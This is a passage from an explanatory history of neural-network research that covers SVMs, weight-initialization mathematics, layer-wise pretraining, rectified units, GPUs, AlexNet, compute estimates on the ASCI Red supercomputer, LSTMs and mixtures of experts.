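This gives a partial answer to the puzzle of 1998. Training a wide enough network is the same kind of well-behaved problem as training a kernel method, so it does not get stuck in a poor local minimum. The answer is partial because the kernel's features are fixed, and ordinary networks improve on fixed features. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tested a convolutional version of the kernel on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and its accuracy was about six percentage points below that of the corresponding finite network. The exact kernel also brings back the $n^2$ problem.

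### Boosting and random forests

Two other methods from the same period combine many decision trees, each of which classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, trains each tree on a random sample of the data, chooses each question using only a random subset of the input variables, and classifies by a vote of the trees. Boosting builds trees one after another, each trained to correct the earlier trees' errors.

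Single decision trees did badly on images, with error rates of 16% and 17% on Cortes and Vapnik's postal digits. They are much better suited to tables, such as a bank's customer records, with columns for age and income. The order of the columns is arbitrary, so a convolutional network has no equivalent of neighbouring pixels to exploit. Boosted trees remained the usual first choice for tables long after neural networks had become the dominant method for images and speech. *Recipe for Fast Large-scale SVM Training* (Glasmachers, 2022) still describes SVMs as a standard method for tables too, with long training times as their main drawback.

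By 2025 neural networks were competitive on tables too. That January, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a Transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 examples. Results were more mixed on TabArena, a benchmark released later in 2025. Boosted trees were still strong, ordinary neural networks caught up when researchers gave them more computing time and combined several of them, and pretrained models such as TabPFN did best on small tables. Small datasets had once been the main reason to avoid neural networks. TabPFN makes up for the lack of data by using a great deal of compute beforehand, which was not possible in the 1990s.

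### Did small computers and small datasets decide it?

Scarce compute and data may have pushed researchers towards methods that work best at small scale, and the case is strong for data. In *Deep Learning*, the slides from a 2008 talk, LeCun acknowledges that deep networks trained only on labelled examples do poorly when they have few of them. On Caltech-101, a popular vision benchmark, a convolutional network got only 20% of images right with 30 training images for each of the 101 categories. Kernel classifiers using hand-designed features got more than 60%, which gave anyone working on that benchmark good reason to choose them.

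Researchers' habits probably reinforced the shortage of large datasets. Fei-Fei Li, who built both Caltech-101 and ImageNet, recalls in Understanding AI that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", and a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far. Researchers who compare methods on small datasets will tend to prefer the methods that do well on them, and will then see little reason to collect larger datasets.

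Limited compute is a weaker explanation. Slow computers favoured SVMs on datasets of a few thousand examples, but a researcher with a large dataset and a slow computer should have preferred a convolutional network, which needed less computation than an SVM to run on MNIST and much less to train on NORB. LeCun and colleagues had predicted in 1998 that the advantage of neural networks "will become more striking as training databases continue to increase in size". SVMs were invented at AT&T, which had the data and even special chips for neural networks. Their guaranteed solutions and clear theory would have appealed to researchers however fast their computers were.

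Researchers still favored SVMs at first, even with a large dataset. SVMs won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, although the second winner barely improved on the first. The leading entries used linear SVMs on elaborate hand-designed features, giving up the kernel to avoid the $n^2$ problem with more than a million images. Training a large convolutional network on that many photographs was still impractical on ordinary processors, so at this scale a lack of compute did help keep the older methods ahead for a while.

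## How did better initialization make deep networks trainable?

For most of the winter, fully connected networks with many layers were usually no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues note in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2007) that researchers seldom reported this because it was a negative result. Much of the trouble came from initialization, the choice of a network's weights before training begins. Random weights of the wrong size make signals fade from layer to layer, but the right size can be calculated with a few lines of algebra.

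### How a signal fades

Take a neuron with $n$ inputs. Suppose that the inputs and the starting weights are independent random numbers that average zero. The neuron adds up $n$ products $w_i x_i$. Each product has variance $\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$, and the variances of independent terms add, so the total $s$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\mathrm{Var}(x).$$

Many networks used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Near zero it is almost a straight line with slope 1, so it leaves small signals nearly unchanged. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal's variance by about $n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$.

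A common rule in the 2000s drew each weight uniformly from the range between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. A uniform distribution between $-a$ and $a$ has variance $a^2/3$, so these weights have variance $1/(3n)$, and each layer multiplies the signal's variance by one third. Ten layers leave

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.000017,$$

or about 0.002% of the original variance. The typical size of the signal, which is the square root of the variance, falls to 0.4%.

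The remedy in Glorot and Bengio (2010), *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, is to make the factor close to 1. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the forward signal keeps its variance if $n_{\text{in}}\mathrm{Var}(w) = 1$. In the backward pass, the error signal of each neuron is a sum over the $n_{\text{out}}$ neurons that it feeds, so the condition there is $n_{\text{out}}\mathrm{Var}(w) = 1$. The two conditions conflict unless the layers have the same width. Glorot and Bengio chose a compromise:

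$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}.$$

For a layer that connects 784 pixels to 1,000 neurons, this gives a variance of about 0.00112. The forward signal's variance falls by 12% across the layer, and the backward signal's rises by 12%. When all layers have the same width, both variances stay the same, and the new rule multiplies the old starting weights by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73.

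At the start of training, the old rule gave the weights in every layer roughly equal slopes. The slope for a weight is the error signal above it times the input below it. Early layers have weak error signals and strong inputs, late layers have the opposite, and with equal widths the two effects cancel. Glorot and Bengio were surprised to measure this, before they saw that their formulas predicted it. The slopes drifted apart during training, especially under the old rule, and Glorot and Bengio suggest that this imbalance may have slowed learning.

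### Training one layer at a time

The first widely noticed success with deep networks came in 2006, from a less direct method. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained each layer on the data before training the whole network on its task, rather than looking for better random weights. This procedure is now known as pretraining.

Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of visible neurons for the data and one layer of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron is either on or off, and the same weights $w_{ij}$ carry signals in both directions. In a typical version, training repeats these steps for each image:

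1. Set the visible neurons $v_i$ to the pixels. Turn on each hidden neuron $h_j$ at random with probability $\sigma(b_j + \sum_i v_i w_{ij})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $b_j$ a bias.
2. Run the weights in reverse to reconstruct the pixels from the hidden neurons.
3. Compute the hidden neurons again, this time from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the difference between how often its two neurons were on together for the real image and for the reconstruction:

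$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \left( \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{reconstruction}} \right).$$

The weights stop changing when reconstructions have the same pairwise statistics as real images. The program then freezes these weights, treats the hidden layer's activity as a new dataset, and trains the next layer on it in the same way. This layer-by-layer training requires no labels. At the end, a slower procedure called fine-tuning adjusts all the layers together.

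Hinton and colleagues built a network with about 1.7 million weights and hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons, and fed in the digit labels only at the top layer. On MNIST it misread 2.49% of test digits after layer-by-layer training and 1.25% after fine-tuning. The best comparable results were 1.4% for an SVM and 1.51% for an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. Training took about a week in total on a 3 GHz processor, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP at one operation per clock cycle.

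The lead over the SVM was only 15 digits out of 10,000. When the group left the network running for another six weeks, its test error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. But in 1998, SVMs had easily won this comparison between methods that do not use the arrangement of the pixels. The training method also came with a theoretical argument that, if each layer learns thoroughly enough, adding another can never reduce a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training data. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that this guarantee does not hold for their quick learning rule, though the argument may still have appealed to a field used to the theory of SVMs.

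Pretraining helped persuade researchers that deep networks were worth another try. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) described the 2006 work as a breakthrough, even though the paper's own results made pretraining largely unnecessary for tasks with plenty of labels.

### What pretraining was fixing

Bengio's group tested whether the Boltzmann machine mattered by replacing it with an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input from a hidden layer. The group then fine-tuned the resulting networks with ordinary backpropagation. It also tried pretraining each layer on the labels. The table shows test errors on MNIST. All the networks except the last one listed had three hidden layers. In the right-hand column, the top hidden layer had 20 neurons.

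| Starting weights | Error | Error with 20 top neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machines | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Autoencoders | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Layer-by-layer training on labels | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Random | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Random, one hidden layer | 1.9% | 5.0% |

Autoencoders worked nearly as well as Boltzmann machines, so the details of the 2006 theory were not essential. Without pretraining, the deep network did worse than the shallow one, which matches the earlier unreported failures.

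Bengio and colleagues believed that pretraining mainly made the network easier to optimize. But in the middle column all five networks had almost no errors on the training images, so optimization had apparently succeeded. They suspected that the top layers were memorizing the training set while the lower layers stayed close to random, so they shrank the top layer to prevent this. The randomly started deep network then misclassified 0.59% of the training images, while the pretrained ones still made no errors. This supports their explanation, though less firmly than they thought, because the randomly started network's test error also fell slightly, from 2.4% to 2.2%.

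Pretraining is also limited because it learns the structure of the inputs, which helps only if that structure is related to the answer. The shape of the ink in an image is closely related to which digit it is, but the structure of financial data is less closely related to future returns. When the group predicted the next month's return on cotton futures, using the target during the pretraining of the first layer reduced the error from 35.8% to 31.4%.

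### The experiments of 2010

Glorot and Bengio asked why plain backpropagation failed. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and tracked the signals and gradients in every layer during training. They used MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a set of 37-by-37 grey images from ImageNet in ten categories, and an artificial dataset called Shapeset, whose images show one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses. The network has to tell which shapes are present. A program can generate as many Shapeset examples as needed, so a network cannot fail for lack of data.

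They compared three activation functions: the logistic function, tanh, and softsign, $f(x) = x/(1+|x|)$, which levels off more gradually than tanh. The table gives test errors for networks with five hidden layers.

| Function and starting weights | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, old rule | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, old rule | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
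| Tanh, new rule | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% | 68.6% |
| Softsign, old rule | 16.3% | 1.64% | 55.8% | 69.1% |
| Softsign, new rule | 16.1% | 1.72% | 53.8% | 68.1% |

The logistic network learned almost nothing on Shapeset, where random guessing among nine equally common classes would give an error of 89%. Glorot and Bengio's explanation is that the top hidden layer at first carries little useful information, so training pushes its outputs towards zero, which reduces their effect on the prediction. Tanh is steepest at zero, but a logistic output near zero lies on the flat part of the curve, so the layer blocks the error signal to all the layers below it. Networks with four hidden layers escaped from this state after about 100 rounds of training, but networks with five never did.

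This casts some doubt on the earlier case for pretraining. The 2007 networks apparently used logistic neurons, and the one with random starting weights had a 2.4% error rate on MNIST. In 2010, a deeper network with tanh neurons and the old initialization rule reached 1.76%. Pretraining had partly made up for a poor choice of activation function.

Two other changes also helped. Replacing tanh with softsign removed nearly all the excess error on Shapeset, even with the old starting weights. It did much less on CIFAR-10, where the new starting weights helped both functions. Glorot and Bengio also tried setting a separate step size for each weight, based on estimates of the error's curvature. With the old starting weights, this improved the tanh network on Shapeset, but less than the new ones did.

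### Why a rule from 1998 did not lead to deep networks

Most of the 2010 remedy had been published by 1998. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) collected practical tricks for training networks, first presented at a workshop in 1996. One was to give the starting weights a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit. The resulting variance of $1/n$ satisfies the forward condition exactly and, in layers of equal width, the backward condition too. The rule that later became common used $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the limit of the weights' range instead of their standard deviation, which reduced the variance to a third.

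*Efficient Backprop* presented the rule as one of many ways to make training faster and more reliable, not as the key to networks with five or ten layers. Researchers also had little reason to want such networks. On MNIST, the new rule reduced the five-layer tanh network's error from 1.76% to 1.64%, no better than the 1.6% that Simard and colleagues had reached in 2003 with a single hidden layer. A researcher who applied the 1998 advice to a deep network and tested it on digits would probably have concluded that depth was not worth the effort.

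The benefit was large on Shapeset, but that experiment was too big for an ordinary workstation in 1998. The network had about 5 million weights, and Glorot and Bengio compared step sizes after 5 million updates on ten images each:

$$5 \times 10^6 \times 5 \times 10^7 \times 6 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP}.$$

At 10 million FLOP/s, this would have taken nearly five years. On the Berkeley group's special-purpose hardware, it would have taken about five days, so a few laboratories could in principle have run it. But the tasks on which people compared methods gave them no reason to try.

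### Rectified linear units and the end of pretraining

A rectified linear unit, which Le and colleagues later used in recurrent networks, computes $f(x) = \max(0, x)$ and does not shrink the error signal when the neuron is active. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, arrived at it from the theory of pretraining. They imagined replacing an on-off neuron with an infinite series of copies, each a little harder to turn on than the last. The expected number of active copies is very close to $\log(1 + e^x)$, a smooth curve that $\max(0, x)$ approximates with little computation.

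They tested the units in networks with two hidden layers, using the hardest version of NORB, which has photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds. They reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Pretraining | Rectified units | On-off units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| First layer only | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Both layers | 15.2% | 18.8% |

Without pretraining, networks of rectified units outperformed pretrained networks of the older units. Skipping pretraining also saved considerable computation. Pretraining made 300 passes through about 233,000 images for each layer, which comes to roughly $10^{16}$ FLOP at about 10 FLOP per weight per image. A convolutional network did far better, with an error of 7.2%, but it used higher-resolution images and was designed around their layout.

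Glorot and colleagues then compared rectified and tanh networks on four image datasets, including a large collection of distorted handwritten characters in 62 classes.

| Function and starting point | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Characters | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified, pretrained | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |
| Rectified, random | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| Tanh, pretrained | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
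| Tanh, random | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |

Pretraining helped tanh networks on every dataset. For rectified networks, Glorot and colleagues report "almost no improvement". This holds for the two larger datasets, the characters and NORB, but on MNIST pretraining still cut errors from 143 to 120. Pretraining had also helped Nair and Hinton's rectified networks on NORB, and their 15.2% error rate is lower than any NORB result in this table. Glorot and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their use of a different pretraining method, autoencoders.

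The number of labels explains much of the pattern. When Glorot and colleagues hid most of the NORB labels, pretraining on all the images helped rectified networks a great deal. The advantage shrank as they restored the labels and disappeared once the network had them all. Pretraining also helped on restaurant reviews, where they had 10,000 labelled examples and 300,000 unlabelled ones. It cut the typical error in predicting a reviewer's rating from at least 0.83 stars to 0.75.

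In 2006, Hinton and colleagues had given a reason to expect that pretraining would matter less with more labels. A label can constrain the weights only by the information it contains, which is about 3.3 bits for one of ten digits. The 60,000 labels of MNIST therefore supply about 200,000 bits for a network with 1.7 million weights, while the images contain far more. The 1.3 million labels of the ImageNet contest, each naming one of 1,000 categories, supply up to 13 million bits. Pretraining had given the weights a workable size and taught the network features that the labels were too few to teach. Better starting rules and rectified units later achieved the first without extra computation, and large labelled datasets achieved the second.

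In 2010, Schmidhuber's group trained deep networks on graphics processors without pretraining. In *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) also skipped pretraining when they trained rectified networks for speech recognition on 300 hours of telephone conversations. The word error rate was about 2 percentage points lower than with logistic-type neurons.

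### Deeper and wider networks

Glorot and Bengio's formula assumes that signals pass through the neurons unchanged, which is wrong for rectified units. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, corrected it. A rectified unit outputs zero for about half of its possible totals, so the mean square of its output is half the variance of the total. Each layer multiplies the variance by $\tfrac{1}{2} n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$, and the signal keeps its size if

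$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \frac{2}{n}.$$

Under the old rule, which gives the weights a variance of $1/n$, the signal's variance halves at every layer. The signal's typical size falls to about 1/2,000 after 22 layers and 1/33,000 after 30. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a 22-layer network trained under either rule, although the error started to fall sooner under the new one. A 30-layer network trained under the new rule but stalled under the old one. When both rules worked, accuracy was nearly the same. A 14-layer network misclassified 33.8% of ImageNet photographs with the new rule and 33.9% with the old one.

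Knowledge of these rules spread slowly. Oxford's well-known VGG group still drew all its starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, regardless of layer size, and had trouble training networks with more than eight convolutional layers. It solved the problem by first training a shallower network and using its weights to start the deeper ones, a form of pretraining with labels. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that in one of VGG's ten-layer designs, the fixed standard deviation would shrink the error signal to about 1/17,000 of its proper size as it passed back from the last convolutional layer to the second.

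Later work applied the same kind of analysis to the training steps themselves. Suppose a network has one input $x$, $n$ hidden neurons without a non-linear function, and one output:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i u_i\, x.$$

If the $u_i$ start with variance 1 and the $v_i$ with variance $1/n$, the output starts at a reasonable size for any width $n$. One training step adds $\theta u_i$ to each $v_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. This changes the output by $\theta x \sum_i u_i^2$, which is about $\theta n x$. The terms in the initial output largely cancel because the weights are random, but the terms in this change all have the same sign, so doubling the width doubles the change. The best step size for a small network is therefore too large for a wide one.

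*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for how each layer's starting weights and step sizes should depend on its width. In the example, the $v_i$ get a starting variance of $1/n^2$ and a step size proportional to $1/n$, which makes the jump about $\theta x$ at every width. Researchers can then find good settings on a small network and copy them to a large one. In a test on CIFAR-10, as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, the best step size shifted about tenfold under the conventional rule but stayed the same under the new one.

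The group chose settings on a model with 40 million weights and copied them to a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for that size, and the search for settings took only 7% as much compute as training it. Settings that limit overfitting do not transfer, however, and transfer to deeper networks or longer training is supported by experiments with Transformers but not by theory.

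### How little compute these discoveries used

Researchers in the 1990s could have checked the central calculation. Passing one image through ten layers of 1,000 neurons takes about 20 million FLOP, or two seconds on LeCun's typical workstation, and one pass is enough to see the signal fade.

Showing that the fading mattered took much more compute. Hinton's week-long run in 2006 and one of Glorot and Bengio's longest runs each used around $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, about half as much as the Montreal language model of 2003. The total compute for the experiments is unknown, but Glorot and Bengio had to choose a step size separately for each network. If they tried five step sizes for each of the 20 results in their table, and each trial used as much compute as the Shapeset run, they would have used about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. That is as much as nearly five hundred 1998 workstations could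 do in a year.

By 2022 the analysis was still algebra, but its users had far larger networks. If the 6.7-billion-weight model read as much text as the original GPT-3 models, about 300 billion word pieces, training it took

$$6.7 \times 10^9 \times 3 \times 10^{11} \times 6 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP},$$

about eight million times as much as one of the Shapeset runs of 2010.

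## Which ideas had to wait for faster computers to prove themselves?

Networks that translate between languages had to wait for faster computers, because even the fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed more than a year for one training run. It is less clear that deep feedforward networks and the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had to wait. A few machines of the late 1990s could have trained them, but researchers had no reason to try deep feedforward networks and lacked the data for the convolutional network.

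### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) is a chip that computes images for video games by doing the same simple arithmetic on thousands of pixels at once. A layer of a neural network needs similar arithmetic, since all its neurons multiply and add in the same way. Support vector machines (SVMs) suited GPUs less well because they have to read memory much more often.

The early gains from GPUs were small. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard's *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006) turned each convolutional layer into a matrix multiplication. In the first layer of LeNet-5, 784 patches of 25 pixels feed six feature maps. The program copies the patches into the rows of a 784-by-25 matrix and multiplies it by a 25-by-6 matrix that holds the weights of one map in each column. Copying takes extra memory because the patches overlap, but the program could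 then use existing fast software for multiplying matrices. This method made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary processor. A GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original, which was only about a third faster than the improved software on an ordinary processor.

Until 2007, programmers had to write general calculations as graphics operations to run them on a GPU. Nvidia then released CUDA, which let them program its GPUs in a language similar to C. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained restricted Boltzmann machines on a GPU 12 to 72 times faster than on a dual-core CPU. Their largest had 45 million weights and took 29 minutes to train on a million examples, compared with more than a day on the CPU. The published networks they surveyed had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

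Moving data was the main obstacle, as it had been for AT&T's ANNA board. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the job took 20 milliseconds. Only 0.5% of that time was spent on arithmetic, and the rest was spent copying numbers between main memory and the graphics card. They therefore kept all the weights on the card and sent the training examples over in large batches.

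In the same year, Scherer and Behnke's *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (2009) reported a speed-up of about 100 times for convolutional networks. Such figures depend partly on how fast the CPU program used for comparison was. Raina and colleagues compared their GPU program with a highly optimized CPU program, which makes their figures more convincing. Even a 40-fold speed-up equals nearly nine years of progress at one doubling every 20 months, and a researcher could get it by buying a graphics card made for games.

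### An old algorithm on a fast card

Schmidhuber's group used the same model of card to test whether deep networks needed pretraining. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained fully connected networks on MNIST with plain backpropagation. Before every pass, they applied new distortions to all the training images, using the elastic method of 2003 plus rotation, scaling and slanting, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

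The last column of the table estimates the training time on an ordinary processor, using the group's figure of 40 for the speed-up.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Error | Time on GPU | Time without GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 500 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 1,500 to 500 (three layers) | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 2,000 to 500 (four layers) | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours | 111 days |
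| 2,500 to 500 (five layers) | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours | 191 days |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours | 180 days |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous record was 39, by a convolutional network with pretraining. A difference of four errors means little, since chance alone would change a count of 35 by about six from one test set to another. The result mattered because a plain network, with no convolution or pretraining, had matched much more complicated methods. Simard and colleagues' plain network had made twice as many errors in 2003.

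Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their own experiment is less one-sided. Without the distortions, a network with 12 million weights would probably have overfitted 60,000 images. The starting weights were also a good size, whether by luck or experience. The group drew them uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of 0.00083, and used a version of tanh with a slope of 1.14 at zero. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each step therefore multiplies the variance of a small signal by

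$$1{,}000 \times 0.00083 \times 1.14^2 \approx 1.09.$$

The variance roughly doubles over the eight steps between nine hidden layers. Under the common rule of the 2000s, it would have fallen to about 0.1% of its original value, so a faster processor might not have been enough.

The amount of computing required was also within reach before 2010. The MNIST run took more than $10^{15}$ weight updates, or at least $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. LeCun's typical workstation would have taken 19 years, but the Berkeley speech group's network of 1998 also took about $10^{15}$ updates, and its hardware finished them in 21 days. At least one laboratory could therefore have attempted the MNIST run twelve years earlier if anyone there had believed that a deep network was worth weeks of its time.

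### What was new in AlexNet

AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is named after Alex Krizhevsky, then a student of Hinton's. Programs could make five guesses about each photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. The winning entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network had an error rate of about 18% and would also have won easily.

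Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describe a network with seven hidden layers and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5 had. It trained on two GPUs for about a week.

Most of the design was old. LeCun's digit networks had already used convolution, shared weights, subsampling and backpropagation. The rectified linear units dated from 2010 or earlier, and tanh is labelled "very bad" by comparison in the slides because it was slow to train. The group also trained on random 224-by-224 patches of each 256-by-256 photograph and on their mirror images, which gave about 2,000 slightly different versions of every photograph. LeCun's group had multiplied its digits in much the same way in 1998. In 2011, Schmidhuber's group had already won contests on smaller tasks with convolutional networks on GPUs.

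Dropout was new. For each training image, the program switches off every neuron in the two fully connected hidden layers with probability one half. If $h_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and $m_i$ is 0 or 1 at random, a neuron in the next layer receives

$$s = \sum_i w_i\, m_i\, h_i,$$

which on average is half of what it would receive with every neuron on. After training, the program keeps all the neurons and halves their outputs to compensate. No neuron can rely on a particular partner being present, so each has to learn a feature that is useful in many combinations. The effect resembles averaging a huge number of different networks that share their weights.

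The fully connected layers held nearly all of AlexNet's weights, so they were the most likely to overfit. According to the slides, the network "overfits a lot", which was also the reason for the patches.

Testing dropout itself took much less computing. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Hinton's group used $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP for its dropout network on MNIST, about as much as the 1998 Berkeley speech network used. Slow computers may have delayed dropout mainly because they kept networks too small to need it.

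### Could a supercomputer of 1997 have trained AlexNet?

Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet took $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to train, about 190,000 times as many as LeNet-5. A typical 1990s workstation would have needed about 1,500 years to train AlexNet.

The fastest computer of 1997 was ASCI Red, which Intel built for the US Department of Energy. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, it was the first machine to exceed a trillion FLOP/s on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large set of linear equations. TOP500's *ASCI Red* gives its speed that November as 1.338 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, AlexNet would have taken

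$$\frac{4.7 \times 10^{17}}{1.338 \times 10^{12}} \approx 350{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about four days. Two graphics cards took longer in 2012.

The real run would have been slower, because a neural network is harder to divide among thousands of processors than a Linpack problem. ASCI Red had 7,264 nodes with about 167 megabytes of memory each. AlexNet's weights alone take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, so the program would have had to split the network across nodes and keep sending numbers between them. If it had reached only 3% of the Linpack speed, the run would have taken four and a half months.

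Access would have been a bigger problem than speed. ASCI Red filled 104 cabinets and was built for defence work. A student could try dozens of designs on two graphics cards at home, but thirty full-size trials would have occupied all of ASCI Red for four months, even at its Linpack speed. Nobody would have given a neural-network group the world's fastest computer for that long during the winter.

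The data did not exist either. Fei-Fei Li's team later collected ImageNet's pictures from the web and paid online workers to label them, but in 1997 there were far fewer photographs online and no such workforce. ASCI Red could have stored the compressed photographs, which took up 27 gigabytes, on its 12.5 terabytes of disk.

By 2007 companies were already using this much computing power. Epoch AI lists two language models from that year that used $7.7 \times 10^{17}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, each more than AlexNet. Both were n-gram models, not neural networks. So for at least five years before AlexNet, organizations with enough computing power were using it for other methods.

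### Ideas that waited twenty years or more

LSTM networks took about 18 years to reach everyday speech recognition. Fernández and colleagues had matched the best published results on TIMIT by 2008, but according to Schmidhuber's history, Google began using LSTM with CTC for speech on phones only in 2015. Translation took a year longer. In 2014 Google researchers showed that one LSTM could convert a sentence into a list of numbers and a second could produce the translation from that list. Google switched its translation service to a larger LSTM system in 2016.

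The table shows how long several training runs would have taken on ASCI Red at its Linpack speed. The compute figures for AlexNet and the last three rows come from Epoch AI.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on ASCI Red |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM on the adding task, 1997 | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | 0.4 seconds |
| Hinton's pretrained digit network, 2006 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 25 minutes |
| Plain deep network on MNIST, 2010 | at least $6 \times 10^{15}$ | 75 minutes |
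| AlexNet, 2012 | $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 4 days |
| First Google LSTM translator, 2014 | $5.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 16 months |
| Mixture of experts for translation, 2017 | $9.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 2 years |
| Google's translation system, 2016 | $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ | over 150 years |

Translation is the clearest case of an idea that needed faster hardware. Data was less of a problem for translation than for photographs, because by the early 1990s researchers had more than a million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament's bilingual records. But the translation system that Google put into service used 13 billion times as much compute as the 1997 adding task.

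Mixtures of experts waited even longer. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton proposed the method in 1991. A small "gating" network looks at the input $x$ and decides how much weight $g_i(x)$ to give each of several expert networks $E_i$:

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

The 1991 mixture of experts divided a task into parts that simple networks could learn, and its inventors tested it on telling vowels apart. It ran every expert on every input, so it saved no arithmetic. In the later version, the gating network gives most experts a weight of exactly zero, and the program skips them. If it runs four experts out of 1,000, the network can have 250 times as many expert parameters as it uses for any one input. Google researchers trained a large translation model this way in 2017. Epoch AI lists a mixture of experts among the improvements behind DeepSeek-V3, a large language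 model from China.

The delay was only partly due to hardware, since someone also had to think of skipping the unused experts. But there was little reason to think of it while networks were small. Skipping experts is useful when a model has enough data to train billions of weights but is limited by computing power, and no network of the 1990s met both conditions.

Schmidhuber's history contains many other early ideas. One is a 1991 system of his own in which one network writes the weights of another. At each step the first network produces two lists of numbers, a "key" $k_t$ and a "value" $v_t$, and adds their products to the second network's weights:

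$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

If the weights start at zero, an input $q$ to the second network then gives

$$W_t\, q = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\, (k_i \cdot q).$$

Each stored value is weighted in proportion to how well its key matches $q$. Transformers do the same but first convert the matches into shares that add up to one, and Schmidhuber therefore calls his system an early Transformer. The resemblance is clear from the formulas, but how much credit the system deserves is a separate question, and Schmidhuber is a party to several disputes over who invented what in deep learning.

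He also credits Fukushima with using rectified linear units in 1969, more than 40 years before they became standard. Slow computers cannot directly explain that delay, because $\max(0, x)$ takes less computation than the S-shaped functions people commonly used. The main advantage of rectified linear units appears in networks with many layers, which few people were training.

### Does compute cause algorithmic progress?

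Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019, better methods had cut the training compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. That leaves about $10^{16}$ FLOP, which the Berkeley speech group's hardware could have done in about five weeks in 1998, so a speech laboratory of the 1990s might have matched AlexNet if it had had ImageNet and the methods of 2019. But researchers might not have been able to find those methods with the computers of the 1990s.

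Two commenters argued over this distinction on the online forum LessWrong, under the post *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. The post presented work from December 2022 by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, who estimated that better algorithms had contributed about as much as extra compute to progress on ImageNet.

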